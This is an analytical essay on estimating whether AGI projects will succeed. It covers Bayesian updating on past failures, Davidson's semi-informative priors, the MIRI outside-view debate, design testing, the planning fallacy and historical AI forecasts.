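In the last column, a single success at one of the very hard goals multiplies the odds by 20, while a success at one of the easier goals only triples them. Failure is more informative at the easier goals, so three failures to finish ordinary software are strong evidence that somebody lacks ability, but three failures to build AGI are poor evidence. A builder who announces only enormous goals may never produce much evidence either way. Outsiders can get more evidence by asking for a smaller goal that an able builder would probably meet and a weaker one probably wouldn't.

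For the same reason, Yudkowsky's failure to finish the Flare programming language would count for more than his institute's failure to build a superhuman AI if both projects had simply failed. But he and his colleagues chose to drop Flare, so not finishing it is weaker evidence.

An able builder can still fail. Suppose the next project is as hard as the goals in the bottom row. Its chance of success before considering the record is 10 percent of 2 percent (for able builders) plus 90 percent of 0.1 percent (for the others), or 0.29 percent. Three misses at the easier goals reduce that to 0.13 percent, and three misses at the very hard ones reduce it to 0.28 percent. The misses at easier goals cut the chance that the builder is able by a factor of seven, but they only about halve the project's chance, because nearly a third of the starting chance came from the far more numerous other builders,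 who occasionally succeed by luck.

All these success rates are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. If able builders met the easier goals 40 percent of the time instead of 60, three misses would leave a 4.5 percent chance that the builder was able, instead of 1.4 percent. Multiplying the ratios assumes that each miss had its own cause. If a builder missed all three goals because computers were too slow, the misses are closer to one miss than three, and counting them as one lowers the chance only to 5.3 percent. If computers were too slow for anybody to succeed, the misses are not evidence about the builder's ability.

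### Somebody's success and this project's share

"AGI by 2036" is a much safer prediction than "AGI by 2036 from this project". To get from one to the other, we multiply:

chance that this project is first = chance that anybody succeeds × this project's share of that chance

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds AGI by 2036. If 72 projects shared that chance equally, each would have a 0.7 percent chance of building it. Equal shares are unrealistic because the projects differ in size. If four projects had 100 people each, the other 68 had five each, and shares were proportional to staff, a large project would have a 6.8 percent chance and a small one 0.34 percent.

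Staff numbers aren't a reliable guide either. GCRI warned that size may be a misleading proxy for the capacity to build AGI, which also depends on talent, money, computing power and whether the approach can work. The four largest projects it identified in 2020 were OpenAI, DeepMind, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Assigning probabilities by size would have grouped the two brain projects with OpenAI.

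Only one project can be first to reach AGI, so the builders' chances of being first can't add up to more than 100 percent. This provides a useful check on their claims. If 72 builders each claimed a 10 percent chance of being first, their claims would add up to 720 percent, and the average claim would be at least seven times too high even if AGI were certain to arrive. A project can still reach AGI after another has, so its chance of reaching AGI at all is higher than its chance of being first.

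Progress in the field can lower a particular project's chance of building AGI first. GPT-6 Astra's results made it more likely that somebody would build AGI soon, but they also increased the share of that probability belonging to large neural networks. They are no reason to raise Hyperon's chance of being first, and probably a reason to lower it.

The builder from the start of this report has missed three goals and wants money for a fourth design. If the builder runs one of the small teams above, the rough starting probability is 0.34 percent. Three misses at the easier goals would reduce it by the same proportion as before, to about 0.15 percent, while three misses at the very hard goals would reduce it only to 0.33 percent. With these inputs, the record changes the probability by a factor of about two, while having a large team rather than a small one changes it by a factor of 20. A funder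 who considers only the builder's past may be neglecting the bigger question of the builder's resources.

### A forecast from failure alone

The most thorough attempt to forecast AGI in this way is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). Davidson, who worked for a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, imagined somebody who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Every year this person learned how much effort was going into AI and whether anybody had built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems could do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to anybody building AGI by the end of 2036, but did not forecast which project would build it. He defined AGI as programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

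He began with Laplace's rule, treating each year as a trial. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 percent chance over the 16 years to 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure because Laplace's rule gives a 1/2 chance of success on the first trial, when there is no record at all. By this rule, the researchers of 1956 should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. An estimate that starts far too high will still be too high after 64 failures. The answer also depends on the length of a trial: if each one lasts a month, the chance of success in the first ten years becomes 99 percent. In a shorter account of the work, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he pointed out that the rule would make the same predictions about touching a goat or building a ladder to the moon.

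He therefore looked for a more sensible first-trial probability, using four reference classes.

| Reference class | Suggested chance of success in the first year | How informative he thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
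| Other major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

He acknowledged that the evidence was thin. His 11 examples of ambitious technologies took a median of 75 years, but he had chosen them from fields that succeeded and had to correct for that by judgement. He had only two examples of developments that transformed society, the farming and industrial revolutions. The data on conjectures were the best, but he doubted that proving a theorem was much like building AGI. He settled on about 1/300 and thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable.

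The rest is the beta-binomial estimate again. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the year after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v is the number of imaginary successes, the same quantity as a above. Davidson usually set it to 1. With N at 300, the chance for 2021 was 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2 percent. (Anyone using Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, should know that it mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4 percent. That would raise the answer to about 15 percent.)

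Sixty-four failures make little difference if you expected the problem to be hard. Somebody who started with a yearly chance of 1/1,000 would have given any 16-year period a 1.6 percent chance of success before the failures and 1.5 percent after them. With a starting chance of 1/50, the estimate would have dropped from 25 to 12 percent. Davidson concluded that past failure alone couldn't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below 5 percent. Anybody who gave a lower figure must have believed from the start that AGI was extremely difficult, or had other evidence.

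### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore built two more versions of the model. In one, each 1 percent increase in all the research ever done on AI counted as a trial. He took 4.3 percent a year as normal growth for a research field and estimated that AI research was growing at 11 percent, so trials were happening faster than usual. This raised the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 8 percent. In the other, each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far counted as a trial, which gave a chance of about 15 percent.

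He gave 30 percent of the initial weight to each of the three versions and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted the weights because nobody had built AGI yet. His final estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, but he thought other reasonable choices could give anything from 1 to 18 percent.

Critics object that no invention has a constant chance of success from the first trial onwards. Inventors in ancient Greece couldn't have made an electric light bulb however many of them tried. By the time Thomas Edison was testing thousands of materials for filaments, other people had already made working bulbs, and his search for a better one resembled a lottery. On this view, early AI researchers had no real chance of building AGI, so their failure isn't evidence about the chance today.

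Davidson agreed that the assumption was unrealistic and tested some alternatives. In one, AGI required several separate achievements, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. When he kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to between 5 and 7 percent, depending on how many achievements were necessary. He also tried counting failures only from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable. This raised the simple estimate only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent, but with a more optimistic first-trial probability of 1/100, the estimate rose from 8.9 to 12 percent.

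The objection is right about how inventions happen, but it doesn't change his numbers much. It matters more for a personal record like Goertzel's if the early attempts never had enough computing power to work.

### How the model looks in 2026

Some of the inputs now look out of date. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 used about $4.6 million of computing, and Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run by 2036 would use $100 million. Discovery Loop's first funding round raised 12 times that amount. AI systems have also begun to help prove famous conjectures, so the rate at which mathematicians solved them is no longer a good guide to the future.

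According to Epoch AI, the model gives AGI about a 6 percent chance of arriving before 2030. If people come to agree that it did arrive before then, by Bayes' rule the odds in favour of a rival model that had put the probability at 50 percent should rise about eightfold. This wouldn't prove the first model wrong, since things with a 6 percent chance do happen. Huang and Brockman's announcements don't settle whether AGI has arrived by Davidson's strict definition.

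Suppose instead that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026. With six more failures counted and only ten years left, the simple version's estimate for 2036 falls from 4.2 percent to 2.6 percent. The person in isolation would have become more sceptical while AI went from GPT-3 to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Davidson's model leaves out any evidence of how close AI is to AGI, which he listed among its weaknesses. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. AI's progress since then is a reason to think the figures are now too low. Forecasters in 2026 use such evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that asked about both AGI and near-term progress on a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of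 tasks an AI system can complete.

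## When knowledge of the design should change the estimate

The calculations so far have used the builder's past, the field's past and the size of the team, but no facts about the new design. The builder will object that if the last three programs failed because they were far too slow, and the fourth runs a thousand times faster, the first three are irrelevant.

Sometimes that is a good objection. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, a character called Plato relies on the outside view even to defend the existence of souls in Hades, until another character asks him how engineers manage to build a new kind of bridge. Engineers can predict whether it will stand without first seeing how often such bridges collapse, because they know how strong steel is and their equations have correctly predicted how thousands of other structures behave.

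No theory of intelligence has a record like that, so anyone judging an AGI design has to decide how far to trust a theory nearly as untested as the design.

### The argument about MIRI's chances

Yudkowsky and his critics argued about this in 2013 in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, the LessWrong discussion in which Shulman listed Yudkowsky's abandoned projects. The person who started the discussion asked what the estimate was based on and what would count as success. Yudkowsky answered that success most obviously meant building a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit well enough with what humans want. He was optimistic mainly because hardly anybody else was trying, and he said it is hard to make a difference where many people are already working.

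One reader replied that this was very good evidence that nobody would make MIRI's work redundant, but didn't show that anybody could solve the problem. Another said that MIRI might well make progress, but that being 80 percent of the way there would be worth nothing if a rival finished first. The same applies to any builder whose plan depends on reaching AGI first.

When readers pressed him, Yudkowsky said that people sometimes do the impossible and that he didn't know how to estimate the chance of it. He called his attitude "heroic epistemology", then suggested "antiantiheroic" as a better name. He wasn't claiming to have proved himself better than the rest of some reference class. He thought the question was a distraction, because people learn and find opportunities by working on the problem itself. He also said he knew of no even-handed rule that would dismiss MIRI's chances without having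 dismissed Google's and Apple's too.

That is a good argument against a rule that gives unusual projects no chance, but a weak one against a rule that gives them a small chance. Suppose 10,000 startups each have a one in 10,000 chance of becoming the next Google. A forecaster who calls each of them very unlikely to do so is right about each, even though the chance that at least one will is about 63 percent. We can't judge the forecaster's rule by the winner alone. A different rule might have picked Google in advance, but only by also picking 5,000 companies that are now forgotten.

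Shulman agreed that one could have high expectations for particular people. He had known Mark Zuckerberg at college and considered him the most promising entrepreneur he knew, because of his intelligence, ambition and earlier achievements in programming and business. Shulman said that on this evidence he would have put Zuckerberg's expected future wealth at hundreds of millions of dollars, even before Facebook. But an expected fortune of $100 million is also what a 1 percent chance of $10 billion is worth, so even a forecast as flattering as this can leave enormous success unlikely. (We also have only Shulman's later account of the forecast, and he had criticised Yudkowsky for citing successes without showing that he had predicted them.)

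Shulman wanted positive evidence of this kind from MIRI. He said that startup statistics, such as figures on founders' experience and repeat founders' results, weren't hard to apply, and that one could add the judgement of the best venture capitalists. Overconfidence was common among founders who succeeded as well as those who failed, so a founder's success didn't show that their confidence had been justified. He added that the most successful companies had usually looked like good bets for ordinary reasons, such as the chance of a useful result well short of the main goal. He could believe that a brilliant young scientist had a good chance of doing work worthy of a Nobel Prize, but he would need much more evidence to believe that someone would do it ten times, since nobody ever had.

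Yudkowsky offered as a counterexample a startup called Quixey, which he had thought was doomed because its idea wasn't good enough. His colleague Michael Vassar had predicted that it would succeed because its founder, Tomer Kagan, would succeed at anything he tried. Quixey got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, so he concluded that Vassar could spot exceptional people. Shulman replied that he had heard Vassar say similar things about a number of people and projects, and that most hadn't turned out like Quixey. Yudkowsky remembered hearing it about only one other person. To settle the question, they needed a dated list of everyone Vassar had praised in this way, but nobody had kept one.

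### When a comparison replaces thinking

By 2017 Yudkowsky had come to believe the outside view was stopping people from thinking about their own projects. He described a conversation with a founder whose product he disguised as "snowshoes". The founder didn't expect his company to outgrow the average firm in a related industry, "flippers". Yudkowsky pointed out that people would use the new product quite differently and that it had few direct competitors. He asked how many of the snowshoes already in use would be worth replacing with the improved version. The founder thought this was too much like fantasy.

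Yudkowsky said he wanted the founder to work out who would buy the product and why, not to be more confident. The founder needed to know this even to match the average firm. This seems right. The average flippers company is a reasonable starting point, but the estimate should change if this company's customers are different, which anybody can check. However, Yudkowsky warned that his account of the conversation was biased, and he didn't report how the company did, so the story can't show that his way of thinking produces better forecasts.

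He also objected to treating a theory as the opposite of evidence. A person with a theory can predict the result of an experiment and then find out they were wrong.

Wei Dai, another participant in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, asked why Yudkowsky wasn't worried about inside views, which typically produce overconfidence, and said that his own inside view gave MIRI's plan a low chance. Two people can look at the same details and disagree, so looking at them doesn't automatically favour the builder. Dai added that typical donors couldn't assess the technical work and had to rely on comparisons. He compared Yudkowsky to philosophers who believed they had solved a philosophical problem, nearly all of whose solutions had turned out to be wrong or at least incomplete.

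### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky had set out a more limited defence of reasoning from details five years earlier. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, divided problems into three groups:

- If we can predict each part precisely, we can calculate a result nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first moon rocket.
- If a problem closely resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be optimistic about it, we should use the outside view.
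- If something is new and its underlying causes have changed, neither method works well. We can then only think through the causes and draw loose conclusions, without numbers, where the arguments are overwhelmingly on one side.

He called this last method the weak inside view. His example was Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady exponential rate. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against somebody who extended the graph to 2015. But human engineers produced that trend, and he thought it would be a mistake to extend it to a time when machines that think a million times faster design the chips. He expected progress to speed up then, but didn't claim to know by how much or whether it would still be exponential.

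A builder could argue in the same way that past failures don't apply to a new design, because earlier systems failed when experts had to enter every fact by hand and this one learns from text. If the builder is right about the cause, the earlier failures are weaker evidence about the new system. But there may have been other causes. One reader of Yudkowsky's article pointed out that chip designers already used computers to design and verify each new generation of chips, and needed more computing each time just to keep progress steady. Making the designer faster might therefore help less than Yudkowsky expected, because the problems were also getting harder. Similarly, a builder who removes the obstacle that stopped the last design may run into another one.

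Hanson doubted the method because it had no record. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he said he preferred to rely on ideas from economists who study growth, because these had helped to explain many different events. Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had worked out himself, which few other analysts had adopted and which nobody had "proven over a history of applications to diverse events". Yudkowsky had said it would be interesting to know which method had done better when a trend and a strong causal argument pointed to different outcomes, but admitted he couldn't think of a historical case. Hanson was cautious about trends too, and put the chance that his own series of growth spurts would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

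The weak inside view therefore justifies giving a past record less weight when its causes have changed, but it doesn't justify high confidence in what the builder predicts instead. It also can't be used to predict a date, as Yudkowsky had already accepted in 2005, so a builder who promises AGI by 2028 needs other evidence for that year.

### What one good result is worth

Suppose we think a design has a 2 percent chance of being sound, meaning it would lead to AGI if somebody finished building it. It then passes a test that sound designs pass 80 percent of the time and unsound ones 20 percent of the time.

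Of 1,000 such designs, about 20 would be sound, and 16 of those would pass. Another 196 would pass from among the 980 unsound designs. So 16 of the 212 designs that pass would be sound, or about 7.5 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because starting odds of 1 to 49 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 4 give new odds of 4 to 49.

Passing the test almost quadruples the probability that the design is sound, but the design is still probably unsound. If it had failed, the probability would have dropped to about 0.5 percent.

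The answer depends mostly on how often unsound designs pass.

| Unsound designs that pass | Chance that a design is sound after passing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 1% | 62% |

(All four rows start from 2 percent and assume that sound designs pass 80 percent of the time.)

An impressive demonstration may belong in the top row, since many systems that will never become AGI can converse fluently or win a game. Nobody can measure how often sound designs pass, because nobody has a set of designs known to be sound. But we can roughly estimate how often unsound designs pass by running the same test on abandoned designs. If most of those pass too, the new design's success is only weak evidence that it is sound.

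One good test result can outweigh three failures and still leave success unlikely. The small team from the previous calculation had a 0.15 percent chance of being first to AGI after missing three moderately hard goals, down from 0.34 percent before accounting for its record. If a test result were four times as likely from a project that would be first as from one that wouldn't, it would raise the team's chance to about 0.6 percent.

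### Results that are hard to fake

A builder who runs five tests and announces only the passes gives much weaker evidence. If the tests are independent, an unsound design has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one, and a sound design is almost certain to. Learning only that the design passed at least one test raises the probability that it is sound from 2 percent to 2.9 percent, instead of 7.5 percent. The builder should therefore name the test and the pass mark in advance, and publish the result either way.

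Yudkowsky and Shulman both wanted predictions of this kind. In 2017 Yudkowsky described asking to see the code for AI experiments before he knew the results, so that he could test his understanding and neither side could change the standard afterwards. In the 2013 discussion he had asked Shulman to name the least impressive thing Shulman thought he couldn't do. Shulman said he would stop complaining if a small MIRI team produced two advances as important as Judea Pearl's causal networks, a widely used method for reasoning about cause and effect. He also suggested having independent AI researchers compare the output of MIRI's workshops with other people's work, where possible without knowing whose was whose.

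Alternatively, Shulman offered to choose something from a list of what MIRI planned to attempt over the next one, three and five years. Yudkowsky objected to the independent judges because he thought academics were terrible at evaluating anything without overwhelming evidence. He believed they would have rejected several ideas he considered correct, including cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later. They argued without settling on a test. The list was the most practical suggestion either made, because choosing a fair test from a builder's own plans is much easier than inventing one for work nobody has described.

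Independent replication guards against other problems, such as the builder making a mistake, tuning the system to the test, or letting the answers leak into its training data. Suppose such problems explain half of the passes by unsound designs, and an outside team would catch all of these problems. Only 10 percent of unsound designs would then pass when the outside team repeated the test, and a pass would raise the estimate to 14 percent instead of 7.5. The outside team needs to set up the test itself, because reusing the builder's data and software could reproduce the builder's mistake.

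It also helps to know whether performance improves predictably with resources. Suppose a design's error rate is 40 percent with one computer, 20 percent with ten and 10 percent with a hundred. The builder should predict about 5 percent with a thousand. If that prediction is right, we have some reason to believe the next one, and a design that has only handled small problems looks more promising. This kind of evidence was missing from the dispute over OpenCog's lack of computing power.

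A predictable curve can also count against a project. If halving the errors takes ten times the computing power, then cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent takes about 2,100 times as much. A builder who spent $1 million on the first result would need about $2 billion for the second. As with Moore's law, the curve is a good guide only while its causes stay the same. Steady progress at answering questions that people have already answered also doesn't show that a system will discover anything new.

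### Asking informed outsiders

A donor who can't read the code can ask someone who has studied the project. Donors repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, for example. Before publishing his review in 2012, Karnofsky had read a very large share of the institute's public arguments and talked at length with its supporters. He had long assumed that his objections came from his own ignorance, and he dropped that assumption only when nobody gave him a convincing answer.

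He worried most that the plan depended on getting a complicated theory right without being able to test it. He imagined that the institute had designed what it believed to be a safe and extremely powerful AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. Even then, he put the probability of a bad outcome above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when people can't learn from mistakes along the way. He admitted he had no tight argument for this. He was comparing the plan with other complex plans, so even his criticism of the design relied partly on the outside view.

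Karnofsky also looked for signs that the institute was suited to its task and found few. It had published no clear goals to measure it against, and it seemed to have passed up chances to test itself. Its supporters cited Yudkowsky's essays on rationality as evidence of unusual ability. Karnofsky enjoyed the essays, but said that good essays about basketball wouldn't show that the writer could play. Supporters also pointed to two famous backers, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Karnofsky found no statement from either man endorsing the institute's specific arguments, and thought, based on their talks, that both disagreed with those arguments. A builder's list of investors can mislead in the same way, since people fund projects for many reasons.

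Karnofsky said in the review what would change his mind, which is its most useful part for other assessors. Clear endorsements from those two backers would have moved him somewhat, and he suggested that the institute produce an innovation that outsiders could recognise as valuable, preferably one it could sell. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. It was a good reason to expect a better-run organisation, but not to think that the plan would work.

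Karnofsky was a charity evaluator, not an AI researcher. One of his technical objections was that advanced AI would probably be a tool like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user, and that the institute had neglected this possibility. AI companies now sell agents that carry out tasks themselves, so his prediction has held up poorly, but his complaint about the lack of testing didn't depend on it.

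Better-qualified reviewers are hard to find. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky said that people who spent years studying the subject tended to agree with him, while most others made up an objection on the spot and stuck to it. Muehlhauser estimated that a good reviewer would need hundreds of hours to work through the arguments. But someone who finds an idea hopeless is unlikely to spend hundreds of unpaid hours on it, so the people who do are likely to be sympathetic even if the idea is wrong. A funder can reduce this bias by choosing reviewers without knowing their opinions, paying them and agreeing to publish whatever they conclude.

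Reviewers should also judge separately whether a design could work and when it will. Shulman gave the example of molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, which the engineer Eric Drexler had promoted. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had found no decisive physical or chemical argument against it. Yet by 2013 it was far behind Drexler's schedule, even allowing for the fact that it had received much less money than he expected. The experts who had doubted his dates had been largely right.

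### Believing and trying

A design can be worth working on or funding even if it will probably fail. Shulman pointed out that it is sensible to fund laboratories working on a malaria vaccine even though most of them won't invent one. Governments had spent over $100 million tracking asteroids, although an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs had about a one in 100 million chance of hitting Earth each year. He thought MIRI's chance of making the decisive difference was well below 10 percent, but he was still glad it existed.

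Suppose 50 independent projects each have a 2 percent chance of success. A funder who backs them all has a 64 percent chance of at least one success, but would be wrong to tell any of the builders that their project will probably work.

Builders may find it hard to work for ten years on something they think has a 2 percent chance of success. Shulman noted that overconfidence can motivate them without being correct, and that other people have no reason to share it. Yudkowsky's best argument for persistence doesn't depend on a high forecast. He said that success rarely comes by the planned route, and that only people who keep working on the hardest part of a problem can notice the route that works.

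He also argued that donors don't need an absolute probability, because they can ask which of the available plans is most likely to lead to a good outcome. This works if they are choosing between two AGI designs that cost the same and would be equally valuable, since they then only need to know which is more likely to succeed. It doesn't work if they could instead buy malaria nets or keep the money for later. Shulman asked whether it would have been better to have ten smart people try to build a Friendly AI from 1960 to 1980, or to have a billion dollars, a large movement and several research teams starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both, but a donor with a limited budget may have to choose.

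A tiny probability can also justify too much. If the prize is the future of humanity, multiplying it by almost any number above zero gives a reason to donate. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that the institute's most prominent figures, including Yudkowsky, rejected it too. In the 2013 discussion, one supporter gave MIRI a 10 percent chance and, when asked where the figure came from, admitted to having more or less made it up. If the case for a project rests entirely on multiplying such a number by an enormous prize, it is better to spend a little on finding out whether the number is roughly right.

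Suppose a project costs $10 million, success would be worth $1 billion to the funder, and a sound design is certain to succeed if funded. If the design has a 2 percent chance of being sound, the project is worth $20 million on average, so funding it without testing gives an expected profit of $10 million. Now suppose the funder can first spend $1 million on the test that sound designs pass 80 percent of the time and unsound ones 20 percent. If the design passes, the project is worth about $75 million and the funder should go ahead, but if it fails, the project is worth only about $5 million and the funder should stop. Testing first raises the expected profit to nearly $13 million, provided the funder stops after a failure.

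## Checking builders' own forecasts for optimism

The planning fallacy affects even experienced people, which matters to a funder who can't afford to test a design and may be tempted to rely on the builder's own forecast. A builder can still be too optimistic despite knowing the project best and having several past delays to learn from. Experiments on ordinary tasks help to explain why.

### Late again

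Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in Canada when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days and took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true delay was longer. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had given as their most accurate prediction. The researchers also asked for a date assuming that everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished even by then.

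In a second study, the researchers tested whether students were optimistic only because they wanted to impress the interviewer. They asked 104 students to predict when they would finish a piece of schoolwork and a chore, such as fixing a bicycle. They told only some of the students that the predictions would be checked, and both groups were equally optimistic. Schoolwork that the students expected to finish in 5.8 days took 10.7 days. They were 74 percent sure, on average, that they would finish it on time, but they did so only 37 percent of the time.

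Buehler and colleagues had another group think aloud while making their predictions. About 71 percent of their thoughts were plans for how the work would go, and only 3 percent were about problems that might come up. Another 7 percent were about their own past projects, nearly all of them projects that had gone well.

When the researchers asked, the students could remember being late, but they attributed their own lateness to causes that were more temporary and more specific to that one task than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness. The researchers give the example of an academic who blames a weekend of unfinished work on a visit from the in-laws, then takes home another full briefcase this weekend because the in-laws are away.

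An AGI builder can explain delays the same way, by saying that an investor pulled out, the computers were too slow, or the chief engineer left. Each explanation may be true, as the students' may have been. The researchers admitted that people who finish late might have had unusually bad luck. But a builder who has had a different piece of bad luck on every project should expect another on the next one.

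### Connecting the past to the present

Buehler and colleagues tried to correct the bias in their fourth study. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and had to be done within one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how long before a deadline they usually finished such work. A third group recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen.

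| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and applied it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past made almost no difference to the students' predictions. Applying it to the task removed the optimism, but the errors stayed as large as before, because students now finished early about as often as late. This correction would help a funder with 50 projects a lot, since the errors would largely cancel out. A funder with one project would still have a date that could easily be wrong, but it would be about as likely to be too late as too early.

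The experiment also shows that a forecast based entirely on memory of the past can be much too pessimistic. The students remembered usually finishing about one day before a deadline, but they finished this exercise roughly four days before it. In the last study, other students read about members of the first group and predicted when they would finish. These observers paid far more attention to the past and guessed 8.5 days on average, when the true figure was 6.8. Their error was slightly larger than that of the people doing the work, who had been too optimistic.

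All these tasks were small and familiar, although *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites further studies that found it in personal, academic and work tasks. A more important difference from building AGI is that students have real deadlines. In the second study, students who had a deadline for their schoolwork expected to finish a week before it and finished about two days before. The deadline made them finish, whereas an AGI builder can miss a date it has announced by years without anyone refusing to accept the work.

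### Misjudging work already done

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that programmers could also be badly wrong about how long their work had taken, even after finishing it. The researchers, from the evaluation group METR, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI.

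Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, when it had actually increased their time by 19 percent. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine learning specialists 38 percent.

The developers couldn't easily notice the mistake, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. An AGI builder has the same problem. If it believes its new tools make it twice as fast, it will naturally expect the next project to go better than the last, but it can't see how long that project would have taken with the old tools.

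The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today, because it was small and used tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for other kinds of work or for later systems. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI seemed to cut task time by 18 percent for ten developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for the newcomers, although both margins of error included no effect.

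METR considers even these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The true saving was therefore probably larger. By then the developers were probably right that AI made them faster, but how much faster was still unclear.

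In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suspects that its staff had the earlier trial in mind. If so, a well-documented mistake can make people more careful, at least when the mistake was about exactly what they are estimating.

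### Seventy years of AI forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, expected AGI forecasts to be poor, partly because most forecasters never found out whether they were right. They analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when machines would match human thinking. The predictions often differed by 50 years or more. The most popular answer was that AI was about 15 to 25 years away, whenever the forecast was made.

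One cynical explanation is that a date 20 years away makes the forecaster's work sound important but comes too late to embarrass them during their career. Another theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found little support for it, since only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

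Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't identify the experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each forecaster had justified the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one option. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a blog post of the same title and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public. The faulty comparison still appears in the two authors' later work, and people still quote it.

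Stuart Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

| Forecaster | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups' forecasts look quite different. AGI researchers, who include the builders we want to check, gave the most optimistic dates. They may know something the others don't. But people who think AGI is a century away are unlikely to spend a career trying to build it, so we would expect builders to be unusually optimistic even without special knowledge. A builder's claim that AGI is close therefore tells us little beyond what we could guess from their choice of job.

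Armstrong and Sotala also counted 15 failed predictions, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them. No machine had matched human thinking by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was bound to be a failure, and the other 80 could not yet be judged.

People who publish forecasts may also be more optimistic than their colleagues. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70 percent of the predictions in one collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists, and people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than 50. That last group now looks right, since the 50 years ended in 2022.

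### Forecasts that grew in the retelling

Anybody checking a builder's old forecasts also has to confirm that the builder made them. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

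Another favourite example is Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others in person. He seems to have been describing what would be technically possible, and it isn't clear that he expected anything like AGI.

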